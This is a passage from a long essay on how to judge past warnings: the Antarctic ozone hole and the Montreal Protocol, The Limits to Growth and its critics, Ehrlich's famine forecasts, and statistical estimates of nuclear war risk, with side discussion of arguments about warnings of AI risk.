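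The complaint about uncertain assumptions was stronger, because the estimates had changed so much. But it did not favour continued production, since a model with missing chemistry can underestimate ozone loss as well as overestimate it. DuPont had also promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. If only measured depletion counted as evidence, the promise would not require DuPont to stop until much of the damage was unavoidable, because the CFCs already in the air would stay there for decades.

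### The measurements at Halley

Halley is a British research station on an Antarctic ice shelf, at 76° south. Since 1956 its staff have measured ozone with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the intensity of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs more strongly. The ratio gives the total ozone overhead in Dobson units. A hundred units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure.

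The first spring's readings were about 150 units lower than the instrument's designer, Gordon Dobson, had expected from measurements at Spitsbergen in the Arctic. The British Antarctic Survey recounts that he suspected a mistake or a faulty instrument until the same thing happened a year later. He then attributed the low values to the polar vortex, a ring of wind that isolates the air over Antarctica in winter and lasts well into spring. He had found the normal Antarctic level of about 300 units, and the ozone hole is a later fall below that level, as the Survey's figures show. People have since wrongly cited this episode as proof that the hole existed in 1956 and that CFCs can't have caused it.

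| Month | Normal level at Halley, 1956–75 (Dobson units) | Level in 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 300 | 155 | −48% |
| October | 300 | 149 | −50% |
| November | 330 | 181 | −45% |
| December | 350 | 260 | −26% |
| February | 300 | 265 | −12% |

In hindsight, the decline in ozone is visible from about 1976, and the University at Albany's *Measured Ozone Depletion* describes it as much faster in the 1980s. The monthly average in spring had dropped below 200 units by 1983, according to the University of Reading. Jonathan Shanklin, whose job included checking the Halley readings, has recalled plotting them for an open day to reassure the public that ozone had not changed. The plot showed that spring values had fallen.

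Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported the decline in ozone and suggested that chlorine was responsible. They pointed out that the reassuring forecasts came from models of the atmosphere at 30° north, which people had accepted by default as estimates for the whole world. The forecasters had extrapolated from a mild climate to the much colder air over Antarctica, much as NASA did with the Shuttle's joints.

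An American satellite's software flagged ozone readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them, so the popular story that it threw away years of low readings is mostly wrong. In 1984 the NASA team noticed that many flagged readings came from Antarctica in October 1983, and compared them with readings from a ground instrument at the South Pole. That instrument showed about 300 units because of an error discovered only later. The team had already submitted a summary of its findings to a conference when the British paper came out. The team's maps then showed that the loss extended over the whole continent.

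The delay came from scientists' reasonable distrust of surprising data, which had served Dobson well in 1956. The long Halley series overcame that distrust because it showed normal ozone levels and came entirely from the same type of instrument.

### Why the loss was sudden and local

The chemistry of 1974 could not explain a loss this large at the height where it occurred. In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, including Rowland, proposed in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* that the missing reactions took place on the surfaces of clouds. Later work added to this explanation.

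1. During the dark Antarctic winter, the vortex traps air that cools to below about −78°C. At that temperature thin clouds form in the stratosphere, which is normally too dry for them.
2. On the cloud particles, the two main reservoirs, chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride, react with each other: ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃. Chlorine escapes as a gas. The nitric acid stays in the particles, along with the nitrogen that would otherwise turn the chlorine back into chlorine nitrate.
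3. When the sun returns at the end of winter, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and these attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide.
4. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at this height, so the second step of the 1974 cycle is too slow. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together, sunlight splits the pair, and both chlorine atoms are free again.

The damage rises steeply because the last step requires two chlorine monoxide molecules to pair up, and doubling the amount of chlorine monoxide produces four times as many pairs per second. Suppose, as a simplification, that the spring loss grows with the square of the chlorine level, and that four units of chlorine destroy half the ozone. One unit would then destroy about 3%, two units about 13% and three units about 28%. Ozone varies naturally from one spring to the next, so observers might miss the loss at one unit and disagree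 about whether the loss at two was real. The loss at three units would be hard to dispute, although chlorine had been rising at the same pace throughout.

Polar stratospheric clouds form only below a threshold temperature, which explains why the hole appeared over Antarctica rather than over the countries that released most of the CFCs. The Arctic has a vortex too, but it is usually warmer and breaks up earlier. There was no such threshold for chlorine, but ozone loss rose steeply as chlorine increased. The loss at Halley was sudden compared with the forecasts, but it took several years, and the hole came back each spring after that.

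Even with the right chemistry, a global average would have hidden most of this damage. The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, or about 5% of the Earth's surface, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026). If a third of the ozone disappeared over an area that size, the world's total would drop by less than 2%, and only for part of the year.

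### The flights of 1987

Chlorine was one of several proposed causes of the ozone loss. Bowman (1986) argued from satellite data that changes in the circulation of the stratosphere had contributed to the decline. Others proposed that solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Chlorine had risen by about 3% a year while October ozone fell by about 3% a year, but these trends alone could not establish the cause, because many other things had also been rising since 1976.

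The rival theories predicted different mixes of gases inside the vortex. In August and September 1987, NASA and other institutions flew two research aircraft into it from Punta Arenas in Chile. Ozone-poor air rising from below would have brought up more nitrous oxide, but the instruments found unusually little. The solar theory required plenty of nitrogen oxides, which were also scarce. Chlorine monoxide, however, was more than a hundred times as abundant as at the same height elsewhere.

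The timing was even better evidence. In late August chlorine monoxide was already high inside the vortex, but ozone had hardly begun to fall. By mid-September ozone was far lower, and as the aircraft crossed the edge of the vortex, chlorine monoxide rose where ozone fell, even in small variations. This pattern was very hard to explain unless chlorine was destroying the ozone, whereas a shared trend over twenty years might be a coincidence.

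It is debatable how much credit the 1974 warning deserves for predicting the hole. Molina and Rowland had identified the gases, the damaging element and the way one atom could destroy many ozone molecules. However, they placed the greatest release of chlorine at 25 to 35 kilometres, and the hole is mostly lower than that and depends on a different chemical cycle. The slow thinning they described did occur, reaching a few per cent over much of the world by the 1990s. Their warning was right about the cause but incomplete about the effects, and it left out a subject on which they had said almost nothing was known.

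Scientists could use laboratory experiments and balloon measurements to check claims in this warning while measured ozone was still normal, whereas the bicycle forecast imagined earlier rested only on a threshold nobody had reached. Those checks gave people good reason to believe that CFCs would do harm, but much less reason to trust any particular estimate of how much or how soon.

### The treaty and the recovery

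Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs, on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying. They acted on the mechanism and an unexplained hole, before anyone had proved that the two were connected. The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Amendments soon replaced the cut with a ban.

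The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that member countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's notice *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the official 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes more recent findings that space debris and leaks of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

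The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the forecasts are on course. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The next year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because weak weather systems had left the vortex unusually strong. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. The level of these gases in the Antarctic stratosphere is a steadier guide. Since about 2000 it has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

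### How to count a harm that people prevented

Molina and Rowland warned of what would happen if emissions continued, but emissions did not continue. In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of CFCs and similar gases kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 it had lost two thirds of its ozone. In the tropical lower stratosphere, ozone held steady until the early 2050s and then fell to almost nothing within about five years, as the air there became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By then people in the simulated world would have been using CFCs for about 120 years. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a paper from an environmental advocacy group, credits the treaty with avoiding hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer, a figure that also depends on models and cannot be checked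 by observation.

Warnings that led people to take preventive action make it hard to judge new warnings by how often old ones came true. Suppose there were ten past warnings. Two of the predicted disasters happened, three did not happen although nobody acted, and five did not happen after people acted to prevent them. The record is 70% if the last five count as correct and 20% if they count as false alarms. Leaving them out gives two out of five, or 40%, which is probably too low because people tend to act on the warnings with the best evidence, so the remaining ones are likely to be worse than average.

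A better method is to weight each prevented disaster by the probability that it would otherwise have happened. We can't estimate that probability from the disaster's absence, because we would expect no disaster whether the warning was true and heeded or false. For ozone, there is a great deal of other evidence. Some of the harm occurred before the treaty took effect, measurements from the aircraft identified its cause, and the damage began to ease after the cause declined. Counting this warning as 95% correct would not be too generous.

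The "millennium bug" of 2000 deserves a lower figure. Programmers had warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January, and governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs. Very little went wrong, even in countries and small businesses that had made few preparations. This suggests that the most dramatic forecasts were exaggerated, although many of the faults that programmers fixed were real. The ozone warning can't be checked in this way, because there was no second Earth where people kept using CFCs. But the warning included a forecast that if people cut emissions, the ozone layer would take about as long to recover as the gases last. That forecast has held so far, and its full test will come in the 2060s.

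## The Limits to Growth: forecasting collapse from exponential growth

American production of CFCs grew by a steady percentage each year in the 1960s, as did much of the world economy. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) examined where such growth would lead for the world's population and industry. They were a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working for the Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy scientists, industrialists and officials. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result would be a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry. People still disagree about whether they were right.

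### The lily pond

Meadows and colleagues explained the danger of exponential growth with a French riddle for children. A lily on a pond doubles in size every day, and in 30 days it will cover the whole pond and choke everything else in the water. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29, with one day left. The lily covers 0.1% of the pond on day 20, about 3% on day 25 and a quarter on day 28, so the owner still sees mostly open water five days before the pond is covered.

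The plant grows at the same rate throughout, and the end comes suddenly only because the pond has a fixed size. A pond twice as big would last one day longer. The same arithmetic makes large mineral reserves less reassuring than they look. In 1970 the world had enough known chromium for 420 years at the current rate of use. But use was growing by 2.6% a year, and at that pace the chromium would last 95 years. Five times as much would last only 154. In general, if reserves would last s years at constant use and use grows at rate r, they last

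ln(rs + 1)/r

The lily pond riddle assumes that we know where the limit is and that growth will keep its pace until it gets there. In a real case, these are the two hardest things to know. Suppose that crowding gradually slows the lily, so that it levels off at half the pond. When it covers 3% of the pond, it will be growing only about 6% more slowly than a lily that never slows down. Few owners could measure that difference, so most couldn't tell at that point whether their lily would choke the pond.

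### How World3 produces a collapse

The team built a computer model called World3 to study world growth. Its main stocks are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth: people have children who later have children of their own, and factories make machines for building more factories. Deaths and worn-out machinery offset some of this growth, but in the late 1960s population was still rising by about 2% a year and industrial output by 7%.

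Other links in the model bring growth to an end. Industry supplies the tractors and fertiliser used to grow food, but industry and farming also cause pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests. As miners use up the best ores, each tonne of metal takes more capital to extract, leaving less for new factories.

Delays then carry the system past its limits. Some pollutants take twenty years to make people ill. Suppose pollution doubles every ten years and takes twenty to cause harm. When people first see the effects of a dangerous level, the actual level is already four times as high. Population can also keep growing for as long as 70 years after couples start having fewer than two children on average, because so many young people have yet to become parents. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

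A population can exceed what its land supports and then settle back, but it collapses if the excess damages the land itself, as when deer with no predators overgraze their range and the soil erodes.

The best-known result is the "standard run", which assumes no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. In 1970 the simulated world still has 95% of its 1900 resources, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but growth uses them up much faster. Mining takes a rising share of capital until investment can no longer replace worn-out machinery. Industry shrinks, and farms that depend on it for fertiliser and energy produce less. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as people die from lack of food and health care.

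Meadows and colleagues deliberately left the time axis of their charts vague and called the exact timing "not meaningful", but they claimed that without major change, growth would certainly stop within a century. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, says that welfare in the run stops rising at about the present day and declines steeply from around 2030.

Herrington also rejects the popular claim that the book predicted that resources would run out by 1990. The claim comes from one of the book's tables, which showed that known reserves of gold would last 9 years and petroleum 20 years if use kept growing. But those figures applied only if nobody found more. Mines have since produced roughly ten times as much gold as the table listed.

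The team then changed the model's assumptions to try to prevent the collapse. With twice the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, food ran short. Even with doubled crop yields and perfect birth control, growth still ended before 2100. They concluded that overshoot and collapse did not depend on any one number in the model.

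### Prices, substitution and steady progress

Critics attacked the data first. The economist William Nordhaus titled his 1973 critique of an earlier version of the model "Measurement Without Data". Meadows and colleagues admitted that for some links, such as the effect of pollution on life expectancy, they had used a best guess after finding that other guesses produced the same general behaviour. They answered that governments were making decisions anyway, using mental models that nobody had written down. That is a good reason to build such a model, but it does not justify their use of the word "certainly".

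The second complaint was that World3 had no prices. When a metal becomes scarce its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and switch to other materials. Meadows and colleagues did include rising costs and substitution in a separate model of a resource like chromium, in which the metal lasted 125 years instead of 95.

Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, put the economists' view into a formula. Output Y depends on technology H, labour L, the flow of natural resources R, land T and capital K. With his estimates for the time, it is

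Y = H × L⁰·⁶ × R⁰·¹ × T⁰·¹ × K⁰·²

The exponent 0.1 on R means that a 1% cut in resources lowers output by about 0.1%. Nordhaus held land constant, let capital grow in step with output, and let resource use shrink by a fixed percentage μ each year as the stock ran down. If technology improves at rate h and population grows at rate n, output per person then grows at the rate

(h − 0.2n − 0.1μ)/0.8

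With population growing by 1% a year and resource use shrinking by 1%, technology has to improve by only 0.3% a year to prevent living standards from falling.

This reassuring result depends on how easily people can replace resources with labour and capital. Nordhaus pointed out that if substitution is difficult enough, the exponent on the scarcest input will rise towards 1. A 1% cut in resources would then reduce output by nearly 1%. The small share of resources in today's economy is some evidence against this, but that share was measured while resources were plentiful.

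Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman and other researchers at the University of Sussex made the strongest technical criticism in *Models of Doom* (1973). They found that adding steady technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it would postpone collapse indefinitely. Most of the improvements in the 1972 model runs that tried to avert collapse were one-time changes. Cutting resource use per unit of output to a quarter makes room for two doublings of output, or about 20 years at 7% growth. But if use per unit keeps falling one percentage point a year faster than output grows, all future use adds up to 100 years' worth at today's rate, and a 250-year stock never runs out. If it falls one point slower than output grows, the same stock is gone in about 125 years.

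So the dispute is largely about whether efficiency grows faster than output. Up to now it has grown more slowly. The UN Environment Programme's figures show that world extraction of materials has more than tripled since 1970, although about half of it is sand, gravel and similar minerals that are mostly abundant. In later versions of World3, a scenario in which technology keeps improving by 4% a year ends in a decline caused by the cost of the technology, but not in collapse. World3's own results therefore support a good part of the Sussex objection.

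The model's defenders have a better case on pollution. Each further reduction is more expensive than the last. Meadows and colleagues cited an estimate for one American city that cutting sulphur dioxide by 42% and soot by 66% would cost $7.5 million, while cutting them by 48% and 69% would cost $26 million. Markets also do not limit pollution that costs the polluter nothing. The ozone layer, for example, had no price, and it was saved by a treaty. Herrington notes that governments still subsidise fossil fuels heavily, although the economist Robert Solow had expected the public to demand higher taxes on scarce resources. Nordhaus agreed that markets do not solve environmental problems automatically, and thought that politics might be the real limit.

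### What the data can tell apart

Herrington compared data available in 2019 with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. She counted how many of ten variables each scenario matched best, allowing ties.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Best matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
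| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptional technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same, plus a deliberate end to industrial growth | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

The two scenarios with the most matches barely differ before 2020, so their scores of 6 and 7 give little reason to favor one over the other. Only one ends in collapse, and Herrington concluded that the data did not settle whether collapse would occur.

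The comparison also could not test whether industrial growth will end, because it ends in all four scenarios. That test would require comparing the data with a rival model in which growth continues. Until the two models' curves separate, a close match with past data has a likelihood ratio near 1 and favors neither model.

Food is an exception, because the model's output already differs from the data. Herrington's figures show modelled food per person moving in the opposite direction to the real supply over the latest five-year period in all four scenarios. Nordhaus reported that in the main run of the 1992 version, food per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% in three decades. According to the UN's food agency, the calories available per person have risen by about a tenth since 1994. This counts against the model's treatment of food and, less directly, against the idea of a resource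 limit.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit data from the past 50 years, which reduced the overall error by 18%. In the adjusted run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030, but they warned that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon". They also found that growth in industrial output had slowed but that output had not yet reached a turning point.

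The better fit only weakly supports the forecast. One adjusted parameter implies more workers than people of working age, and another lengthens the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. The fit to the data on food and human welfare got worse. Nebel and colleagues also saw signs of a turnaround in the UN's Human Development Index, which fell after 2019, but the fall coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and the index has since risen above its old level.

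A long fall in world industrial output per person, without a war or pandemic to explain it, would be much better evidence. Measuring the causes directly is harder. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) noted that the model's non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, the stocks that trigger its collapses, are hard to assess with the available data. The economist Lincoln Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, had already called ultimate limits to growth incontrovertible and imminent ones "unproven and unprovable". However, a forecast that gives a date for an imminent limit can at least be proved wrong.

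### Ehrlich's famines and the bet on metals

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes. Famines did kill several million people in that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere. But world food production grew faster than population, helped by new varieties of wheat and rice, and the world's death rate fell.

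Ehrlich had said that it was too late to prevent the harm. His prediction therefore cannot be defended in the way that the ozone warning rightly is, by arguing that others prevented the harm.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Paul Ehrlich to a bet on raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals' total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher after ten years, and Ehrlich's side would pay if it was lower. The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, yet all five prices fell after adjusting for inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

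The result shows that rapid population growth need not make metals more expensive within a decade, but not that Simon would have won at any other time. Katherine Kiel and two fellow economists later calculated the outcome of the same bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won somewhat more than half. Metal prices were high in 1980, and a recession soon brought them down. The bet also did not concern famine, and ten years is short compared with the century that World3 covers.

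### The price of leaving out the date

Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He could have said only that population would outrun food some day, with no risk of being refuted, but he would have gained less from being right.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of a great famine within ten years, spread evenly at 9% per year. Another is sure it will come within 200 years, at 0.5% per year. If the famine comes in year six, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 18 to 1. If ten years pass without one, it favours the second by 9.5 to 1, because the first gave this outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 95%. A third forecaster, who says only that famine will come eventually, assigns no probability to any year, so neither outcome can raise or lower that forecaster's credibility in this way.

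An undated forecast is also less useful to anyone who has to act on it. A government will store grain if it expects famine within ten years, but may do better to fund crop research if it doesn't know when the famine will come.

*The Limits to Growth* falls between these extremes. Its claim that growth would stop within a century will be proved wrong if the world economy is still growing in the 2070s. Herrington reads the standard run as showing no downturn before roughly the present, so most of the years since 1972 provide little evidence for or against the claim. The book didn't deserve the ridicule it got for a missed date in 1990, but it also deserves little credit for not having been proved wrong yet.

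### Warnings that come too early

Someone who does not know where a danger begins may have to give the same warning many times. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends such people in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

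Alexander argues that "this might be the dose that harms you" was not a false prediction at 100 mg. He works through the numbers for another example, the fear that sending Ukraine more powerful weapons would provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that each new weapon carries a 2% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any. Even if the risk were real, three weapons in a row would have a 94% chance (0.98³) of provoking no nuclear attack, so three safe steps lower the probability that the risk is real only from 50% to 48.5%.

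How much safe outcomes count against a warning depends on how confident the warning was. If the doctor had put the risk at 50% for each dose, three safe doses would reduce the probability that the doctor was right from 50% to 11%. People rarely attach a number to their warnings, so they can sound certain when they issue them and cautious afterwards.

Alexander limits his defence to risks that keep rising until they are close to certain, such as the risk of poisoning as a drug's dose increases or the risk of death as a man ages. He contrasts these with an invented character, Penny Panic, who says before each election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. This doesn't become more likely with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her. She should lose trust faster if she gives a 98% chance each time than if she gives 2%.

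People often disagree about whether this condition holds. Decades of pharmacology support it for drugs. For economic growth, Meadows and colleagues thought that a finite planet guaranteed it, while the Sussex group thought that progress could keep moving the limit. Alexander includes AI in his list on the grounds that it must become powerful at some point. Sceptics can accept that and still deny that more power brings catastrophe ever closer to certainty, so comparing each new step to another dose of a drug assumes the point in dispute.

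The condition also does not settle what to do. Water is deadly in large enough amounts, but that does not mean a doctor should object to every glass. The patient needs to know roughly how close the dangerous dose is, and blood tests after each smaller dose could help show this. Survival alone gives much less information. Some space shuttles, for example, returned safely despite damaged O-rings.

### Being right by always saying no

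Another mistake is to conclude from many failed alarms that alarms always fail. People who argue this way about AI often cite overpopulation. Alexander objects in another Astral Codex Ten post that one failed warning proves very little. People have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. To learn from this history, we would need to know how often each kind of mistake happens, and examples picked to win an argument don't show that.

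*Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, also on Astral Codex Ten, describes a guard at a pillow warehouse that hardly anyone wants to rob. Every noise he hears turns out to be the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because he would say "it's the wind" whether or not there were robbers.

Alexander then imagines an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes worry about the colour of the lava, and the queen punishes them for false alarms. Others secretly follow the rule that the volcano is never erupting, and she promotes them. Even 500 years might not expose them, since there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of no eruption in that time. The queen also becomes overconfident. If she starts out 99.9% sure that the volcano is quiet and ten advisers agree, she may feel surer still, although their agreement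 adds no evidence because all ten are repeating the rule she began with.

The rule is still a reasonable starting point. Someone who doubted every prediction of famine or shortage in the last century would have made better forecasts than Ehrlich. But the same rule would have led them to dismiss Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning without looking at the chemistry.

### How much more worried should anyone expect to become?

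The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people become much more worried about AI whenever an impressive new model appears, even if they had expected it. He argues that this often reveals an earlier mistake, because people who expect to be more worried later should usually be more worried already.

His rule is that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability for something will ever grow x times as large. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 1% chance but thinks it 60% likely that new evidence will raise this to 2%. That possibility alone contributes 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%, which is already more than 1%, so the person's beliefs contradict each other. The rule also limits how far confidence can be expected to fall. Anyone who is 99.99% sure of disaster must think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

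Within these bounds, some increases in worry are quite predictable. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passengers should expect, with 80% probability, to see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, although they will probably survive. Jumping to 50% at that point would mean they had not believed their original figures.

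Carlsmith found such an error in his own work. He had published an estimate of 5% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then, which together imply a risk of about 8% if the systems arrive. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened when he saw them than an 8% risk would warrant, so he decided that 5% had been too low. His correction assumes that the fear would be well founded. As he acknowledges, people with a phobia of flying can also predict that they will be terrified on the plane, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate of a crash.

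He also criticises people who count evidence for only one side. He once heard somebody say they would accept evidence as grounds for concern about AI "but only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning arguments that don't depend on observation. A supporter of World3 who counts every close match as confirmation but ignores the rising food supply makes the same mistake.

### Crying wolf

In the fable, a boy shouts "wolf" so often when there is none that the villagers ignore him when one comes. They are right to stop trusting him if he shouts just as often on days without a wolf as on days with one, because his shouting then carries no information. But they should return to what they believed about wolves before he started, not conclude that there are none. Alexander makes the same point about pundits who kept predicting Fidel Castro's death. Their failures were a reason to ignore them and consult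 life-expectancy tables, which still showed an old man's chance of dying rising each year.

Critics accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf, because new models keep coming out without the catastrophe. Alexander discusses a Californian bill, later vetoed, that would have required safety tests for the largest models. Opponents said that the same people had feared smaller models, which turned out to be safe. Alexander replies that asking for a test is different from predicting a disaster, just as the doctor did not predict that 100 mg would kill.

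That reply works only for people who presented the danger as a possibility at the time. Anyone who said that a particular model would probably cause a catastrophe has made a failed prediction and should lose trust for it, as Ehrlich did. His failure is a reason to doubt his next forecast, but it is almost no evidence about a different danger that other people have studied. Nordhaus had spent twenty years criticising *The Limits to Growth*, but he wrote that false cries of "wolf" in the past do "not mean that the woods are safe", and he thought it reckless to dismiss newer environmental warnings out of hand.

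## Nuclear war: what the years since 1945 show

Most warnings of nuclear war have not included a date, but some of the best known have, as Ehrlich's predictions of famine did. C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a British official, gave one in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960. He called it a certainty that, if governments failed to agree to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years, and that within ten "some of those bombs are going off".

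Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and none has exploded by accident. Snow reasoned that if enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the world's stockpile more than tripled between his speech and its peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986. A defender of Snow could say that his condition did not hold, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all tests except those underground in 1963, but Snow did not expect the tests themselves to cause the disaster.

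His reasoning is sound if each bomb carries a fixed risk, but predicting a date requires an estimate of that risk, which he did not give. Public estimates of stockpiles since 1945 add up to more than two million warhead-years. If each warhead had more than about a 1 in 600,000 chance of exploding by accident in a year, at least one would very probably have done so by now.

Bertrand Russell set a longer deadline in *The Future of Mankind* (1950), writing that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a huge loss of population, or a single world government. UnHerd (2021) points out that none of them did. Coates, in *Bertrand Russell, nuclear war, common sense*, recalls that Russell published another book in 1959 "to prevent the catastrophe which would result from a large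 scale H-bomb war". Russell was wrong to think there were only three possible outcomes, since rival states kept both their bombs and their independence for fifty years, but this doesn't show that they were safe.

Later warnings were often too vague to be proved wrong. Humphry (1982) quotes George Kennan, a former US ambassador to Moscow, who compared the arms race to "lemmings heading for the sea" but gave no date.

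### What 81 years can rule out

If Snow's "certainty" meant at least a 90% chance within ten years, it implied an annual risk of at least about 21%. At a 21% annual risk, the chance of 81 safe years is about 1 in 100 million. Lower rates fit the record much better.

| Chance of nuclear war per year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
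| 5% | 1.6% | 99% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against an annual rate of 5% or more. But it favours a rate of 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one, so someone who thought those two rates equally likely in 1945 should still give the higher one a 32% chance. The difference matters because war in the next century is probable at 1% and improbable at 0.1%. Even if no nuclear war occurs, the evidence will not favour the lower rate by twenty to one until about 2276.

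In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg applied Laplace's assumptions to 70 years without nuclear war and got an average estimate of 1.4% a year, with a 90% range from 0.07% to 4.1%. Extending the calculation to 81 years lowers the estimate only slightly, to 1.2%, with a range from 0.06% to 3.6%.

All these figures assume the same risk every year, which is certainly false. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen said that Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. If one in three was right, and the war would have been nuclear, those two weeks carried as much risk as forty years at 1% a year. An average over 81 years is therefore a better description of the past than a prediction of the future, because the future may include many such crises or none.

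### The long peace

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the absence of war between the great powers since 1945, which historians call the long peace, reflects a real change. These powers had fought each other in most decades of the previous few centuries. Pinker's explanations include the spread of democracy, growing trade, international organisations and a loss of respect for military glory. The economist Michael Spagat has pointed out that Pinker did not claim the decline of violence was inexorable, and that much of the book would still hold even if war had not declined.

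An argument of this kind relies on reasons why war has become less likely, as well as on the length of the safe record. Russell's chicken would likewise have learned more from the farmer's plans than from another week of meals. But those reasons can weaken. An observer in 1913 could also have pointed to growing trade and almost a century without a general European war.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether war statistics show a change. He restated and discussed his 2018 study of the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. He tested a model from the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who thought that wars start at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law.

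Under a power law, the number of wars falls by a fixed factor each time the death toll is multiplied by ten. Clauset's best estimate for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths implies a factor of only about 3.4. To show how strange this pattern is, he imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the real average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see many tiny people before meeting a giant, and might conclude too early that giants had died out.

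Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then generated artificial histories by keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the real list. Of these histories, 62% contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. A quiet period like the one since 1940 is therefore likely to appear somewhere in such a record even if nothing has changed.

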